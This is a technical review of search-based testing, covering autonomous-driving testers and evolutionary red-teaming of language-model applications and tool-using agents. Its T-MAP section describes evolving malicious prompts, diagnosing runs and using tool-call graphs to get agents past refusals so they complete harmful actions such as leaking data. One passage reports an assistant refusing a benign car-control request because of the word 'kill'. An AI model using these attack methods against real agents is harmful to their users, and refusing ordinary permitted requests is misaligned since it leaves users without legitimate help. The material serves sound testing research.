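Liang and Zheng's MARL-OT uses trained agents and scripted driving patterns instead of evolving a population of tests. The agents, three by default, learned to surround the car under test in 15 minutes of training in an environment without roads. Surrounding a car is much easier to learn than making it crash. The dangerous behaviour comes from the scripted patterns, such as cutting in front of the car and braking, which are based on real pre-crash situations.

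Liang and Zheng gave each tester 200 runs on each type of road, not counting training, and repeated the experiment five times. MARL-OT's violation rate was between 9.3% and 14.9%. The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 136.2%" over a single-agent learner, which controls each vehicle independently. That figure comes from T-intersections, where the rate was 11.1% for MARL-OT and 4.7% for the single-agent learner. On merging roads the rates were 11.1% and 11.0%.

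The comparison favours MARL-OT in several ways. A violation counts only if at least two other vehicles are close to the car, which is the situation MARL-OT's agents train to create. The description of the single-agent learner doesn't include the scripted patterns, so the scripts may explain as much of the gain as the cooperation does. The genetic baseline was also weak. It ran 10 generations of 10 tests, which would make 100 runs rather than 200, and it beat random testing on only four of the seven road types.

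### A result that did not replicate

MORLOT learns during the testing session. Ul Haq and colleagues used it to look for violations of six requirements, such as staying in lane and not hitting the vehicle in front. It combines reinforcement learning with many-objective search, a family of methods for working on several goals at once, with a focus on those not yet achieved. For each requirement, MORLOT keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. At every step, it chooses an action using the table for whichever requirement, among those not yet violated, had the highest reward at the previous step.

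Ul Haq and colleagues tested the TransFuser driving system on three roads in the CARLA simulator, in four-hour sessions with ten repeats. A simulation took five minutes on average, so a session had about 48 runs. MORLOT spent part of each session learning, at first mostly through random exploration. It still clearly beat random search and two many-objective genetic algorithms, MOSA and FITEST, on all three roads. The largest difference was in collisions with the vehicle in front. On the straight road and the left turn, MORLOT caused such a collision in all ten repeats, and the other testers never did.

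Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with random testing 20 times per road and found that MORLOT's advantage came from how the software detected collisions. With one setting at its default, the random tester recorded a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. The simulator's sensors often registered contact while that distance was still slightly above zero, so many of the random tester's collisions did not count. MORLOT's code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor registered contact, so the two testers were in effect using different oracles.

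| Tester | Violations, straight road | Violations, left turn | Violations, right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random testing, with sensors | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |
| Random testing, distance only | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |

When both used sensors, MORLOT and random testing did not differ significantly on any road. Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun MOSA or FITEST, which also never hit the vehicle in front in the original study, so the same fault may have affected them.

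The replication gives two reasons why MORLOT learned so little. The first is that its rewards conflicted or gave useless feedback. Once it had violated the easy requirements, MORLOT tended to pursue collisions with static objects such as traffic signs. It earned a high reward when the car came close to these objects, but the car almost never hit them, so MORLOT wasted the rest of the session. The reward for keeping the car from its destination was also uninformative, because it fell as the car moved along the route, almost regardless of what MORLOT did.

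The second reason is the state space. A table of action values works only if the learner returns to the same states, so continuous quantities such as speed and position have to be grouped into a manageable number of values (*discretised*). MORLOT's code instead joined 19 continuous values into one label, so nearly identical traffic situations had different labels and the table gained a new row at almost every step.

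Giamattei and colleagues then simplified the task to one requirement, not hitting the vehicle in front. They replaced the table with a deep Q-network, the kind of learner GARL uses, which can generalise between similar states. They compared it with random testing and the table-based learner on that requirement, again for four hours with 20 repeats per road. The deep Q-network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn. The table-based learner still did no better than random testing on any road, so removing the conflicting rewards was not enough.

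On the left turn, the new agent did significantly worse than random testing. It earned reward for bringing the two vehicles closer together, and it learned to do this by steering the front vehicle. On this road, getting closer rarely led to a collision, so the agent got worse at finding failures as it got better at earning reward. The random tester mostly drove the front vehicle straight ahead into an obstacle at the start of the bend, where it blocked the lane and the car under test ran into it.

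During the first 50 minutes, when it was exploring, the new agent found collisions at about the same rate as random testing. A good genetic search, which this study did not include, would have found more in that time.

### Learning which simulator to use

Multi-fidelity testing divides tests between simulators that differ in speed and realism. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) pairs a simulator that has detailed physics and sensors with one that simplifies them and runs 1.8 to 4 times faster. Red-teamers can similarly practise on a cheaper stand-in for the target model.

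SimFusion's predictor estimates the probability that a test would have the same verdict in both simulators, which Sorokin and colleagues argue is easier to learn than whether the car will fail. They trained versions of it on 592 scenarios run in both simulators. During the genetic search, SimFusion runs a test in the simulator that needs less compute if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise in the other one.

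The team tested two driving systems in three scenarios, with six repeats and 2.5 to 6 hours per search. One baseline used a surrogate model to predict fitness and sent only uncertain cases to the slow simulator. The table gives the average number of failures that the slow simulator confirmed.

| Method | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimFusion | 246.8 | 177.3 | 43.8 |
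| Search with a fitness surrogate | 164.0 | 87.7 | 36.5 |
| Expensive simulator only | 76.2 | 128.7 | 16.2 |
| Cheap simulator only | 16.7 | 0 | 6.2 |

Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as searching with the expensive simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the search with a fitness surrogate. It also ran the expensive simulator 31% fewer times than the search that used only that simulator (3,085 runs against 4,500).

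Running more tests does not fully explain the gain. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion found 38% more failures than the expensive-only search with slightly fewer tests, 305 against 320. Most of the improvement seems to come from mixing the simulators, for reasons that are not clear, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the predictor. Compared with assigning tests to the two simulators at random, SimFusion found only 17% more failures for one driving system and 22% more for the other. For the lane change, that implies about 36 failures with random assignment, compared with 16 for the expensive simulator alone.

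The fast simulator detected only 11% of the failures that the slow one found for one driving system, and 25% for the other. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% and 62.3% of scenarios, but mostly because both reported a pass. When the team reran a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator during the search, 20% of the braking tests and 16% of the lane-change tests failed in the slow one.

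The braking predictor's F1 score also fell during the search, from 0.87 to 0.74. This score combines how often the predictor is right when it predicts agreement with how many of the real agreements it identifies. The 0.74 comes from a small sample, but a fall is plausible because the search moves toward dangerous tests, where the simulators disagree most.

### The order and the split

The table summarises the main experiments. Training counts toward the budget only where the agent learns in the same simulator that runs the tests.

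| Method | Budget | Repeats | Baselines | Training counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGAA | 2 hours | At least 10 | AmbieGen, Frenetic | No |
| Dynasto | 4,000 runs | At least 10 | Random, genetic search, two learners | Yes |
| MARL-OT | 200 runs | 5 | Random, genetic search, single-agent learner | No |
| MORLOT | 4 hours, about 48 runs | 10 | Random, MOSA, FITEST | Yes |
| MORLOT replication | 4 hours | 20 | Random; also the table-based learner in the redesign | Yes |
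| SimFusion | 2.5 to 6 hours, about 120 to 410 runs | 6 | Each simulator alone, fitness surrogate | Only in a separate estimate |

Only Dynasto's experiments directly compare two orders of training and search, and the results were better when training finished before the search began. None of these teams tried using a search to find dangerous scenes and then training an agent in them. This might help an agent that rarely sees a failure in ordinary scenes.

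There is even less evidence about how the budget should be split between training and search. RIGAA's shares are shares of the first population, not of the budget. Dynasto has results for two splits, one where training takes all of the runs and one where it takes three quarters of them. Its genetic baseline searches over actions instead of starting conditions, so it does not show what happens without training.

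The best split probably also depends on how often a team can reuse what it has trained. RIGAA's agent learns from a generic model of a car rather than from the software under test, so a software update doesn't make it obsolete. Dynasto's agent learns the weaknesses of one controller, and SimFusion's predictor learns from the results of one driving system, so both might need retraining after a major update.

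For SimFusion, collecting the training data for the braking scenario took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as one search. Sorokin and colleagues spread this time over six searches, which raises the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. If a team used the predictor for only one search, finding each failure would take about 152 seconds, compared with 142 for the slower simulator alone.

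## Genetic search over prompts and tool-using tasks

When a genetic algorithm raises a fog setting from 0.12 to 0.13, the landing will probably be similar, but a sentence has no numeric settings to adjust in this way. Cutting two prompts at a random point and swapping the ends, as GARL does with its chromosomes, usually produces nonsense, and changing a random letter produces a typo. Testers have two main ways around this. They can evolve a short description of the request and have a language model write the request from it, or they can evolve whole prompts and have a language model mutate them.

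### Evolving a description of the request

STELLAR evolves descriptions, with each test represented as a list of feature values in three groups. *Content* features cover what the user wants, such as the type of venue, the cuisine and the minimum rating. *Style* features cover how the user asks, such as how politely or with how much slang. *Perturbation* features imitate damage to the text, such as missing words, fillers like "uh", or a word that speech recognition has confused with one that sounds the same.

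Sorokin and colleagues used 13 features for navigation requests, with about 11.7 million possible combinations. They converted every value to a number. Values with a natural order became evenly spaced fractions, so ratings of 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 became 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Values without an order, such as hospital, bar and restaurant, became 0, 1 and 2.

Ratings and venues therefore need different crossover and mutation operators. For ratings, both operators tend to produce values close to the parents', as they would for a car's speed. For venues, crossover swaps the parents' values and mutation picks another value at random, because venues such as hospitals, bars and restaurants don't lie on a scale.

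Before a test runs, a set of rules removes combinations of values that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop. A language model then receives the remaining values with ten example requests and writes a request of at most 12 words. Two domain experts reviewed 50 of these requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. STELLAR also discards requests that are nearly identical to others in the population, since the model can write similar sentences from different values.

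### A request for a Thai café

BMW's in-car navigation assistant, one of the systems in the study, answers each request with a sentence and a structured list of venues. The feature values below are invented, but they lead to a failure that the team recorded.

| | Venue | Cuisine | Minimum rating | Politeness | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | Restaurant | Thai | 4 | Polite | None |
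| Parent 2 | Café | German | 5 | Neutral | None |
| Child after crossover | Café | Thai | 4 | Polite | None |
| Child after mutation | Café | Thai | 4 | Polite | Filler words |

The language model might turn the last row into the request "Could you, uh, find a Thai café rated 4, please?" In the recorded failure, the assistant replied, "Hmm, no Thai cafes nearby. Want me to look for Thai restaurants?" A matching venue existed, but the assistant failed to retrieve it.

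Sorokin and colleagues give each run two scores between 0 and 1, and the search tries to lower both. The content score compares the venues in the answer with the request. The type of venue has a weight of 2, and every other requirement has a weight of 1. If a mismatch earns nothing and the total is divided by the sum of the weights, a Thai restaurant rated 4 scores 2/4, or 0.5, and a German café rated 4 scores 3/4, or 0.75. The oracle reports a failure below 0.75, so the restaurant fails and the café just passes. An empty list gets full marks only if no matching venue exists.

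For the response score, a judge model rates whether the reply addresses the request (weighted 0.55), is clear (0.30) and offers a next step (0.15). A low score on either this measure or the other one counts as a failure.

These scores give the search something like a near miss. A request that produced the German café is a better parent than one that produced a perfect match, although both passed. The check for the wrong bill in the earlier example only passes or fails. STELLAR can measure how close an answer came to failing here because the request and the answer are both lists of properties that a program can compare.

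The team sorted the assistant's failures into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems. The expert found all nine realistic and had never seen two of them in earlier testing. In one, a perturbed word made the assistant misread the name of a place. In the other, the assistant gave the driver technical instructions, such as applying a payment filter. However, one of the nine types was a failed call to the assistant's server. STELLAR found 91% of these failures, which suggests that a search for low scores can also use runs on faults that have little to do with language.

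### Failure counts against random and combinatorial testing

In the original study, Sorokin and colleagues gave each tester two hours per model on safety questions and three hours on navigation, with six repeats and about 1,000 tests per run. STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines on average, and up to 4.3 times as many.

The team's extended study covers five systems. Each run takes two hours and includes about 900 tests. The study compares STELLAR with random testing and with *combinatorial testing*, which picks tests to cover the combinations of values of any four features. The table shows failure counts averaged over the language models the team tried in each system.

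| System | Models | STELLAR | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | 6 | 207.0 | 82.9 | 77.3 |
| Navigation, open-source | 3 | 136.0 | 47.6 | 49.5 |
| Navigation, BMW | 3 | 195.9 | 122.2 | 124.7 |
| Car control, open-source | 3 | 90.3 | 57.3 | 24.9 |

STELLAR's advantage over random testing ranged from 1.6 times as many failures on BMW's navigation assistant to 3.6 times as many on the open-source car-control system, where users ask for changes to lights, windows or heating. But on the car-control system, STELLAR found only 1.6 times as many failures as combinatorial testing.

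On the fifth system, BMW's own car-control prototype, guided search had little or no advantage. GPT-4o was the only one of the three models on which it did significantly better than unguided testing. Even with GPT-4o, random testing found 281 failures, and two variants of STELLAR that also reward diversity found 278 and 293. With GPT-5, combinatorial testing found 36 failures, random testing 32, and the two variants 31 and 29. The team doesn't explain the result. Perhaps the features describe which devices the user wants to change, while the failures depend on details of wording that the features don't capture.

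The extended study contradicts itself about the same two variants. According to its text, there is no statistically relevant difference between them and plain STELLAR on safety questions, but its table shows an average of 207 failures for STELLAR and 115 and 120 for the variants. With GPT-4o, the corresponding counts were 216, 96 and 114, and the standard deviations were between 9 and 17. The table is the better guide, so rewarding diversity reduced the number of failures found but widened the range of failure types.

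None of these failures is very rare. Random testing found the fewest on safety questions with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 21 each, or roughly one in every 40 tests. STELLAR's advantage was also largest on these two models, where it found 7.5 and 4.3 times as many failures as random testing. With DeepSeek-V2-16B, where random testing already found 198, it found only 2.1 times as many. This is encouraging for finding rare failures, but GPT-5 in BMW's car-control prototype also failed rarely, and guided search didn't help there. Rare failures leave room to improve on random testing, but the encoding and the score still have to guide the search toward them.

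### Using a language model as the mutation operator

A search over features can find only failures that some combination of those features produces. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) illustrates this limit. Its genome encodes a prompt's strategy rather than its words, and its archive has 216 cells for different strategies, text encodings and lengths. The search filled 36 of them, and coverage levelled off around generation 20 of 30. A larger budget would have been useful only with a larger genome.

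Evolving the prompt itself removes this limit, but it needs an operator that can rewrite text sensibly. *EvoFlint* (2026) names Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, as its closest precursor. Rainbow Teaming uses MAP-Elites, a form of quality-diversity search that keeps the best test found in each cell of a grid of test types. EvoFlint extends this to multi-turn conversations and uses a language model to mutate the strategies.

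Mutating tests with a language model adds knowledge that numerical mutation lacks. For the agent that might pay the wrong bill, a numerical mutation could raise the number of files in the folder from five to nine, whether or not that number had affected the last result. A language model can read the record of the run, identify that the agent chose the file by its name, and propose two names that are harder to tell apart. *PACEvolve* (2026) describes this as the main difference from traditional evolutionary algorithms, whose operators are fixed.

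The same knowledge can also narrow the search in a way that random mutation does not. *PACEvolve* reports that language models often propose ideas similar to those already in their context, so the search gets stuck on variations of a mediocre solution.

The size of a mutation is also harder to control in text. An engineer can make a numerical mutation smaller by reducing a parameter, but asking for a small change to a prompt guarantees very little about how the agent's behaviour will change. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters to make mutations of low, medium or high strength. The model edits descriptions of policies in ordinary language, then turns them into programs. In 252 searches on fixed budgets, the training improved both control over how much behaviour changed and the efficiency of the search. For small and moderate changes in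 behaviour, mutating the description also preserved more of the parent's fitness. *ELMER* evolved programs rather than red-teaming prompts, but its results suggest that training can restore some of the control over mutation size that a search loses when it moves from numbers to text.

### T-MAP: evolving prompts for agents with tools

*T-MAP* (2026) applies evolutionary search to agents that use tools. The tester plays a malicious user who asks the agent to do something harmful, so the method looks for misuse rather than mistakes such as the agent paying the wrong bill. The search is offline because each prompt is complete before the agent starts work.

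T-MAP keeps a grid with eight types of risk, such as leaked data or lost property, and eight styles of asking, such as role play or a hypothetical question. Each of the 64 cells holds the best prompt so far for that combination, together with a record of what the agent did. T-MAP starts with one prompt in each cell and then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the cells where the agent did not refuse, and picks a target cell at random.
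2. A language model reads the records of both runs, and notes what helped in the parent's run and what went wrong in the target cell's.
3. The model uses these notes to write a new prompt for the target cell, and the agent runs it.
4. A judge model gives the run a level from 0 to 3. The new prompt replaces the old one if its level is higher. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two runs and keeps the prompt that got further.

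At level 0 the agent refuses or makes no tool calls. At level 1 it tries, but a tool call fails. At level 2 it completes part of the harmful action, and at level 3 it completes all of it. The levels serve as fitness, so partial completion scores better than refusal. They are much coarser than a distance in metres, so T-MAP needs the direct comparison to break ties.

The notes from step 2, which *T-MAP* calls cross-diagnosis, let the search reuse what worked in one cell of the grid when writing a prompt for another. A style of asking that worked for one type of risk might work for another, as long as the new prompt also fixes whatever stopped the last attempt.

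The model that writes the prompts is also given a *tool call graph*. For each pair of tools the agent has used in sequence, the graph records how often the step succeeded, how often it failed, and why. In Slack, the most reliable sequence was listing channels, searching messages, and then posting a message. In the file system, it was listing a directory, searching, and then reading files. With this record, the model can favour sequences the agent can complete. The graph starts empty and grows with every run. *X-AgentRed* (2026) instead selects combinations of services from an explicit graph of the dependencies between tools, before it writes any scenarios. This avoids using runs to learn the graph, but known dependencies don't show which steps a particular agent tends to get wrong.

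### What T-MAP found

The team tested GPT-5-mini in five environments: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. DeepSeek-V3.2 diagnosed the runs, wrote the prompts and judged the results. T-MAP had 300 prompts per environment, plus the 64 that filled the grid at the start. The table gives averages over the five environments.

| Method | How it writes a new prompt | Cells refused | Cells realised |
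|---|---|---|---|
| One try per cell | From the risk, style and list of tools | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Repeated independent tries | The same, many times | 63.1% | 10.0% |
| Iterative refinement | From the same cell's last run | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Standard evolution | From a successful prompt in another cell, without diagnosis | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | From both runs and the tool call graph | 12.5% | 57.8% |

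"Realised" means the best prompt in a cell reached level 3. On average, T-MAP achieved this in 37 of the 64 cells. This figure differs from the usual attack success rate, which would be the share of the 300 attempts that worked.

The result for repeated independent tries is almost exactly what chance would give. With 300 to 364 prompts spread over 64 cells, each cell gets five or six tries. If each try succeeds 1.9% of the time, the chance of at least one success per cell is 9% to 11% (from 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). At the same rate, it would take about 45 tries per cell, or 2,900 runs per environment, to match the 57.8% that T-MAP reached with 364 runs. The real number would probably be higher than 2,900, because some cells are harder than others.

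T-MAP led standard evolution by 34 to 36 percentage points in Slack, Gmail and the browser, but by only 12.5 points in the file system and 8 in code execution. In a later repeat with three random seeds, T-MAP realised an average of 54.8% of cells across the environments, compared with 22.4% for standard evolution and 10.5% for independent tries. Standard evolution did worse than in the main experiment, and its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points in the file system. If anything, the main experiment therefore understates T-MAP's advantage.

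T-MAP also found more ways to cause harm. It produced an average of 21.8 distinct sequences of tool calls that reached level 3, compared with 12.8 for standard evolution and 6.0 for independent tries. When the team connected the agent to two or three sets of tools at once, 46% of T-MAP's distinct sequences used tools from more than one set, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods.

When the tool call graph was removed from T-MAP, the share of realised cells fell from 58.4% to 45.7%, and the share that ended in tool errors rose from 11% to 20%. Without cross-diagnosis, the realised share fell to 49.8% and refusals rose from 11.9% to 15.6%. The graph mostly helps the agent complete the actions it starts, and cross-diagnosis mostly helps the tester get past refusals. The two drops in realised share add up to 21 points, which accounts for most of the gap between T-MAP and standard evolution.

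The choice of language model mattered even more. In code execution, *T-MAP* realised 56.2% of cells with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker, 32.8% with Qwen3.5-397B and 18.8% with Gemma-4-31B. Standard evolution with DeepSeek-V3.2 realised 48.4% in the same environment, or 33.3% on average over the three seeds. A simpler search can therefore match or beat a more sophisticated one if it uses a better mutator. The team found that less capable models wrote poorer prompts and diagnoses, while models with stronger safety training more often refused to write attacks. Swapping the mutating model in effect changes the search algorithm, so results from before and after the swap are not comparable.

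Runs were cheap compared with driving simulation. A full search cost about $4 in four of the environments and $13.67 in the file system, where the run records were much longer. Each run cost between one and four cents, including the models that diagnose and judge. When the target was Claude Opus 4.6, a more expensive model, the target alone cost $20.51.

These tests ran in sandboxes. Deployed agents often have permission checks or ask the user to confirm an action, and the team warns that the realised share may not hold in practice because of these safeguards.

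### When a small change of wording changes everything

The loop of proposing, running, scoring and selecting clearly works on language, but a small change to a test may not produce a small change in the result. In the tests of BMW's car-control prototype, one request asked the assistant to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan". The assistant refused the whole request, and the team suspects that the word "kill" made it look malicious. "Turn off the fan" would mean the same thing and differ in only one style feature, but a search could not tell from its score that the "kill" version fails.

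Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured how common such jumps are in the same kind of search space, though they were trying to improve prompts rather than find failures. They measured the distance in meaning between each pair of prompts from their optimisation runs and estimated how far apart two prompts could be before the accuracy of one no longer predicted the accuracy of the other. That distance was about four times as large for labelling financial terms as for the other two tasks, which were writing financial formulas and AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses everyday apps. The landscape was therefore rougher for the formula and agent tasks than for labelling.

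*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) reports similar roughness when language models evolve programs. In one task, most programs did badly, a few did very well, and hardly any fell in between, which leaves a search few near misses to select.

On rough landscapes, the genetic part of a genetic algorithm may add little. Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of proposing new prompts. Each ran for 10 rounds of three candidates and used the same language model to write them. The simplest made random rewrites of the best prompt, guided by a summary of its errors. The second was a genetic algorithm in which the model performed crossover and mutation. The third used several agents that wrote code to analyse the errors.

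| Method | Financial formulas | Financial terms | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 67.5% | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| Random rewrites with error summaries | 85.5% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 85.5% | 76.2% | 79.8% |
| Agents that analyse errors | 86.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

All three improved on the original prompt by similar amounts. On AppWorld, the genetic algorithm beat random rewrites by three of the 168 test tasks. Most of the improvement seems to have come from feedback about errors and a capable writer, and crossover and a population seem to have added little.

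T-MAP's results, by contrast, favour using a population. Iterative refinement, which improves each cell's prompt using feedback from its own last run, realised 15.6% of cells. Standard evolution, which borrows from other cells but does no diagnosis, realised 32.5%. The results probably differ because the number of goals differed. Zhu and colleagues sought one good prompt per task and could use all 30 candidates to find it. T-MAP sought 64, with about five tries for each, so a cell that could borrow a successful approach had a large advantage over one that had to discover it alone.

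## Scoring a run when judges err and outcomes vary

A driving test can measure in metres how close a car came to a crash, but an agent's run usually ends in a yes-or-no verdict. Another language model often gives that verdict and may get it wrong. In both fields, the same test can also give different results when repeated.

### Why a yes-or-no score leaves a search blind

A genetic algorithm chooses parents by comparing scores. Suppose one random test in a thousand fails, and a test scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. A starting population of 20 tests then has a 2% chance of containing a failure. Otherwise all 20 tests score 0, selection picks parents at random, and the search is no better than random testing until it finds a failure by chance. That takes 1,000 runs on average, slightly more than the 900 or so in one of STELLAR's two-hour searches.

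One remedy is to have the judge give a continuous score. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) call yes-or-no output "insufficient during search" in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. In their safety tests, a judge model rates each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) during the search, and they use yes-or-no verdicts to count the failures afterwards.

A model that gives good verdicts may give poor continuous scores. A judge's *precision* is the share of the answers it flags that are real failures, and its *recall* is the share of real failures that it flags. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). The original STELLAR study, by Sorokin and colleagues, found that DeepSeek-V3 was the best judge of safety when it gave verdicts (F1 of 0.80) and by far the worst when it gave continuous scores (0.40). The team chose GPT-4o-mini, which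 reached 0.79 on both.

Graded levels are easier for a judge to assign. T-MAP uses four, from refusal to a completed harmful action. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, has people label replies to harmful requests on five levels: refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. The top three levels count as harmful, so one such scale could supply both the fitness and the oracle. But with so few levels, many tests get the same score.

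A tester can also try the same design in several tasks and count the failures. For example, the tester could run the folder containing two similar bills with ten differently worded requests. A folder that causes three wrong payments would then rank above one that causes only one. This takes ten runs per test, and the count is noisy. If one folder makes the agent fail 20% of the time and another 10%, the second will tie with or beat the first 38% of the time. Counting also helps little with very rare failures, because ten runs at a failure rate of one in a thousand give a score of zero 99% of the time.

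Some systems leave a structured record that a program can grade without a judge. In the car-control tests, Sorokin and colleagues compare the state the user asked for with the car's final state, setting by setting. A temperature two degrees off scores better than one eight degrees off, and changes nobody requested count against the assistant. An agent's tool calls and the final state of its accounts allow similar checks. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses fixed checks wherever these records are sufficient, and a judge model only where the request or the action needs interpretation. The same approach seems a sensible default for a search.

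### How accurate judges are

Sorokin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge in each of their three case studies. Its F1 was 0.79 on safety, 0.71 on navigation and 0.96 on car control. The safety figure comes from 1,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs, but the navigation figure comes from only 30, each rated by ten people at BMW, and the car-control figure from about 50. The BMW raters agreed only moderately about how direct an answer was, so a judge could hardly match all of them. Asking the judge several times and combining its answers cost more without a significant gain.

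Agent runs are harder to judge than single answers because the evidence may lie in any of dozens of steps. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, compared five judges on 5,219 recorded runs from four collections. JEV is a model that returns bounded answers instead of written explanations. Each judge rated the risk of a run from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The table gives averages across the collections for three of the judges.

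| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 77.1% | 79.2% | 77.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.9% | 64.1% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.0% | 37.2% | 49.4% |

JEV and GLM-5.2 have similar F1 scores, but GLM-5.2 misses more unsafe runs and JEV raises more false alarms. Both did worse on long runs. JEV's F1 was 85% on runs of five to eight steps and 58% on runs of more than 16. The long runs came mostly from different collections, so length may not be the only cause. A GLM-5.2 judgement cost about 1.5 cents, as much as some of T-MAP's complete runs, while a JEV judgement cost about 0.02 cents.

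Other recent judges agree with people about nine times in ten. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs of agents operating phones for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, and their best judge judged 90.9% of them correctly. The human labellers agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manually checked safety verdict on 269 of 300 conversations.

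These averages hide large differences between kinds of failure. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language-model judges detected agents stuck in a loop with an F1 of 84% to 90%, but detected unwanted side effects with an F1 of only 27% to 34%. Paying the wrong bill is much more like a side effect than a loop, so the lower range is more relevant here, though it is rough because only 19 of the runs had side effects.

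Accuracy also depends on what the judge reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent and introduced one fault into each, such as a refund without an eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults of these four types, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct originals just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

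An agent that pays November's bill again instead of December's will probably still report that it has paid the bill, so a judge needs the tool calls to catch the mistake. But checking the steps isn't enough to catch every failure. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge caught only 9 of 50 replies containing an invented promise.

A correct judgement is useless if it doesn't affect the score. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers found 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, and the automated quality gate flagged none. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores.

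### Eight failures among five hundred false alarms

A judge that is right nine times in ten can be of little use for finding rare failures. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 runs, and one in 1,000 is a true failure. The judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good runs | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

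The tester gets about 508 flagged runs, of which 8 are real failures, so the precision is 1.6%. On a benchmark where half the runs are failures, the same judge would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86, higher than any average in Wang and Gao's comparison. A benchmark score is therefore of very little use for predicting performance on rare failures unless it comes with the false-alarm rate.

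For half of the flagged runs to be real failures, the judge could wrongly flag only about one good run in 1,250. To be 95% confident that a judge is this accurate, the tester needs about 3,750 good runs, even if the judge flags none of them. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3.6%, or 360 false alarms in 10,000 runs.

The same problem appears in real data at much higher failure rates. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests email agents that remember earlier messages, and looks for replies in which the memory causes a violation, such as passing one person's information to another. A human annotator checked the judge's labels on 855 cases. The judge's labels matched the annotator's on 90.6% of them. The judge flagged all 81 real violations, but also 80 cases that were not violations. Only about half the alarms were correct,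 even though nearly one case in ten was a real violation. With the same error rates and one violation per 1,000 cases, there would be about 100 false alarms for every correct one.

If a tester only wants the failure rate, there is a standard correction for known judge errors, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example above, the flagged share is 5.075%, so the formula gives (0.05075 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 0.1%, which is the true value. But if the tester had estimated the false-alarm rate as 4.9% instead of 5%, the result would be 0.23%, more than twice the true value. With an estimate of 5.1%, it would be negative. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction also fails when a gate flags nothing, as theirs did, because there is no signal to correct.

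A successful search raises the judge's precision because it increases the share of runs that fail. At one failure in 20 runs, the judge in the example would have a precision of 46%. Precision is lowest at the start of the search, when it is most important to identify which tests to build on.

A second judge can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would reduce the 508 flagged runs to about 6 real failures and 25 false alarms, which a person could read in an afternoon. But judges tend to share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety judges and found several kinds of request on which they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. A judge's accuracy fell as low as 17% on examples that the other judges all got wrong.

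### How a search exploits a judge's mistakes

The false alarms described so far happen by chance, but a search makes them more common because it keeps whatever scores well and produces more of it. Suppose a judge tends to flag any run in which the agent mentions two bills, even if it pays the correct one. Folders that lead the agent to mention both bills then score well and become parents, and their offspring inherit whatever caused the mention. After some generations, the population may consist largely of tests that trigger false alarms. The reported success rate then rises even though the agent makes no more wrong payments than before.

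*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the best evidence that this happens. It covers five attack methods against four language models, and an automated judge selected the apparent successes. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. They were lenient towards the attacks, counting a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

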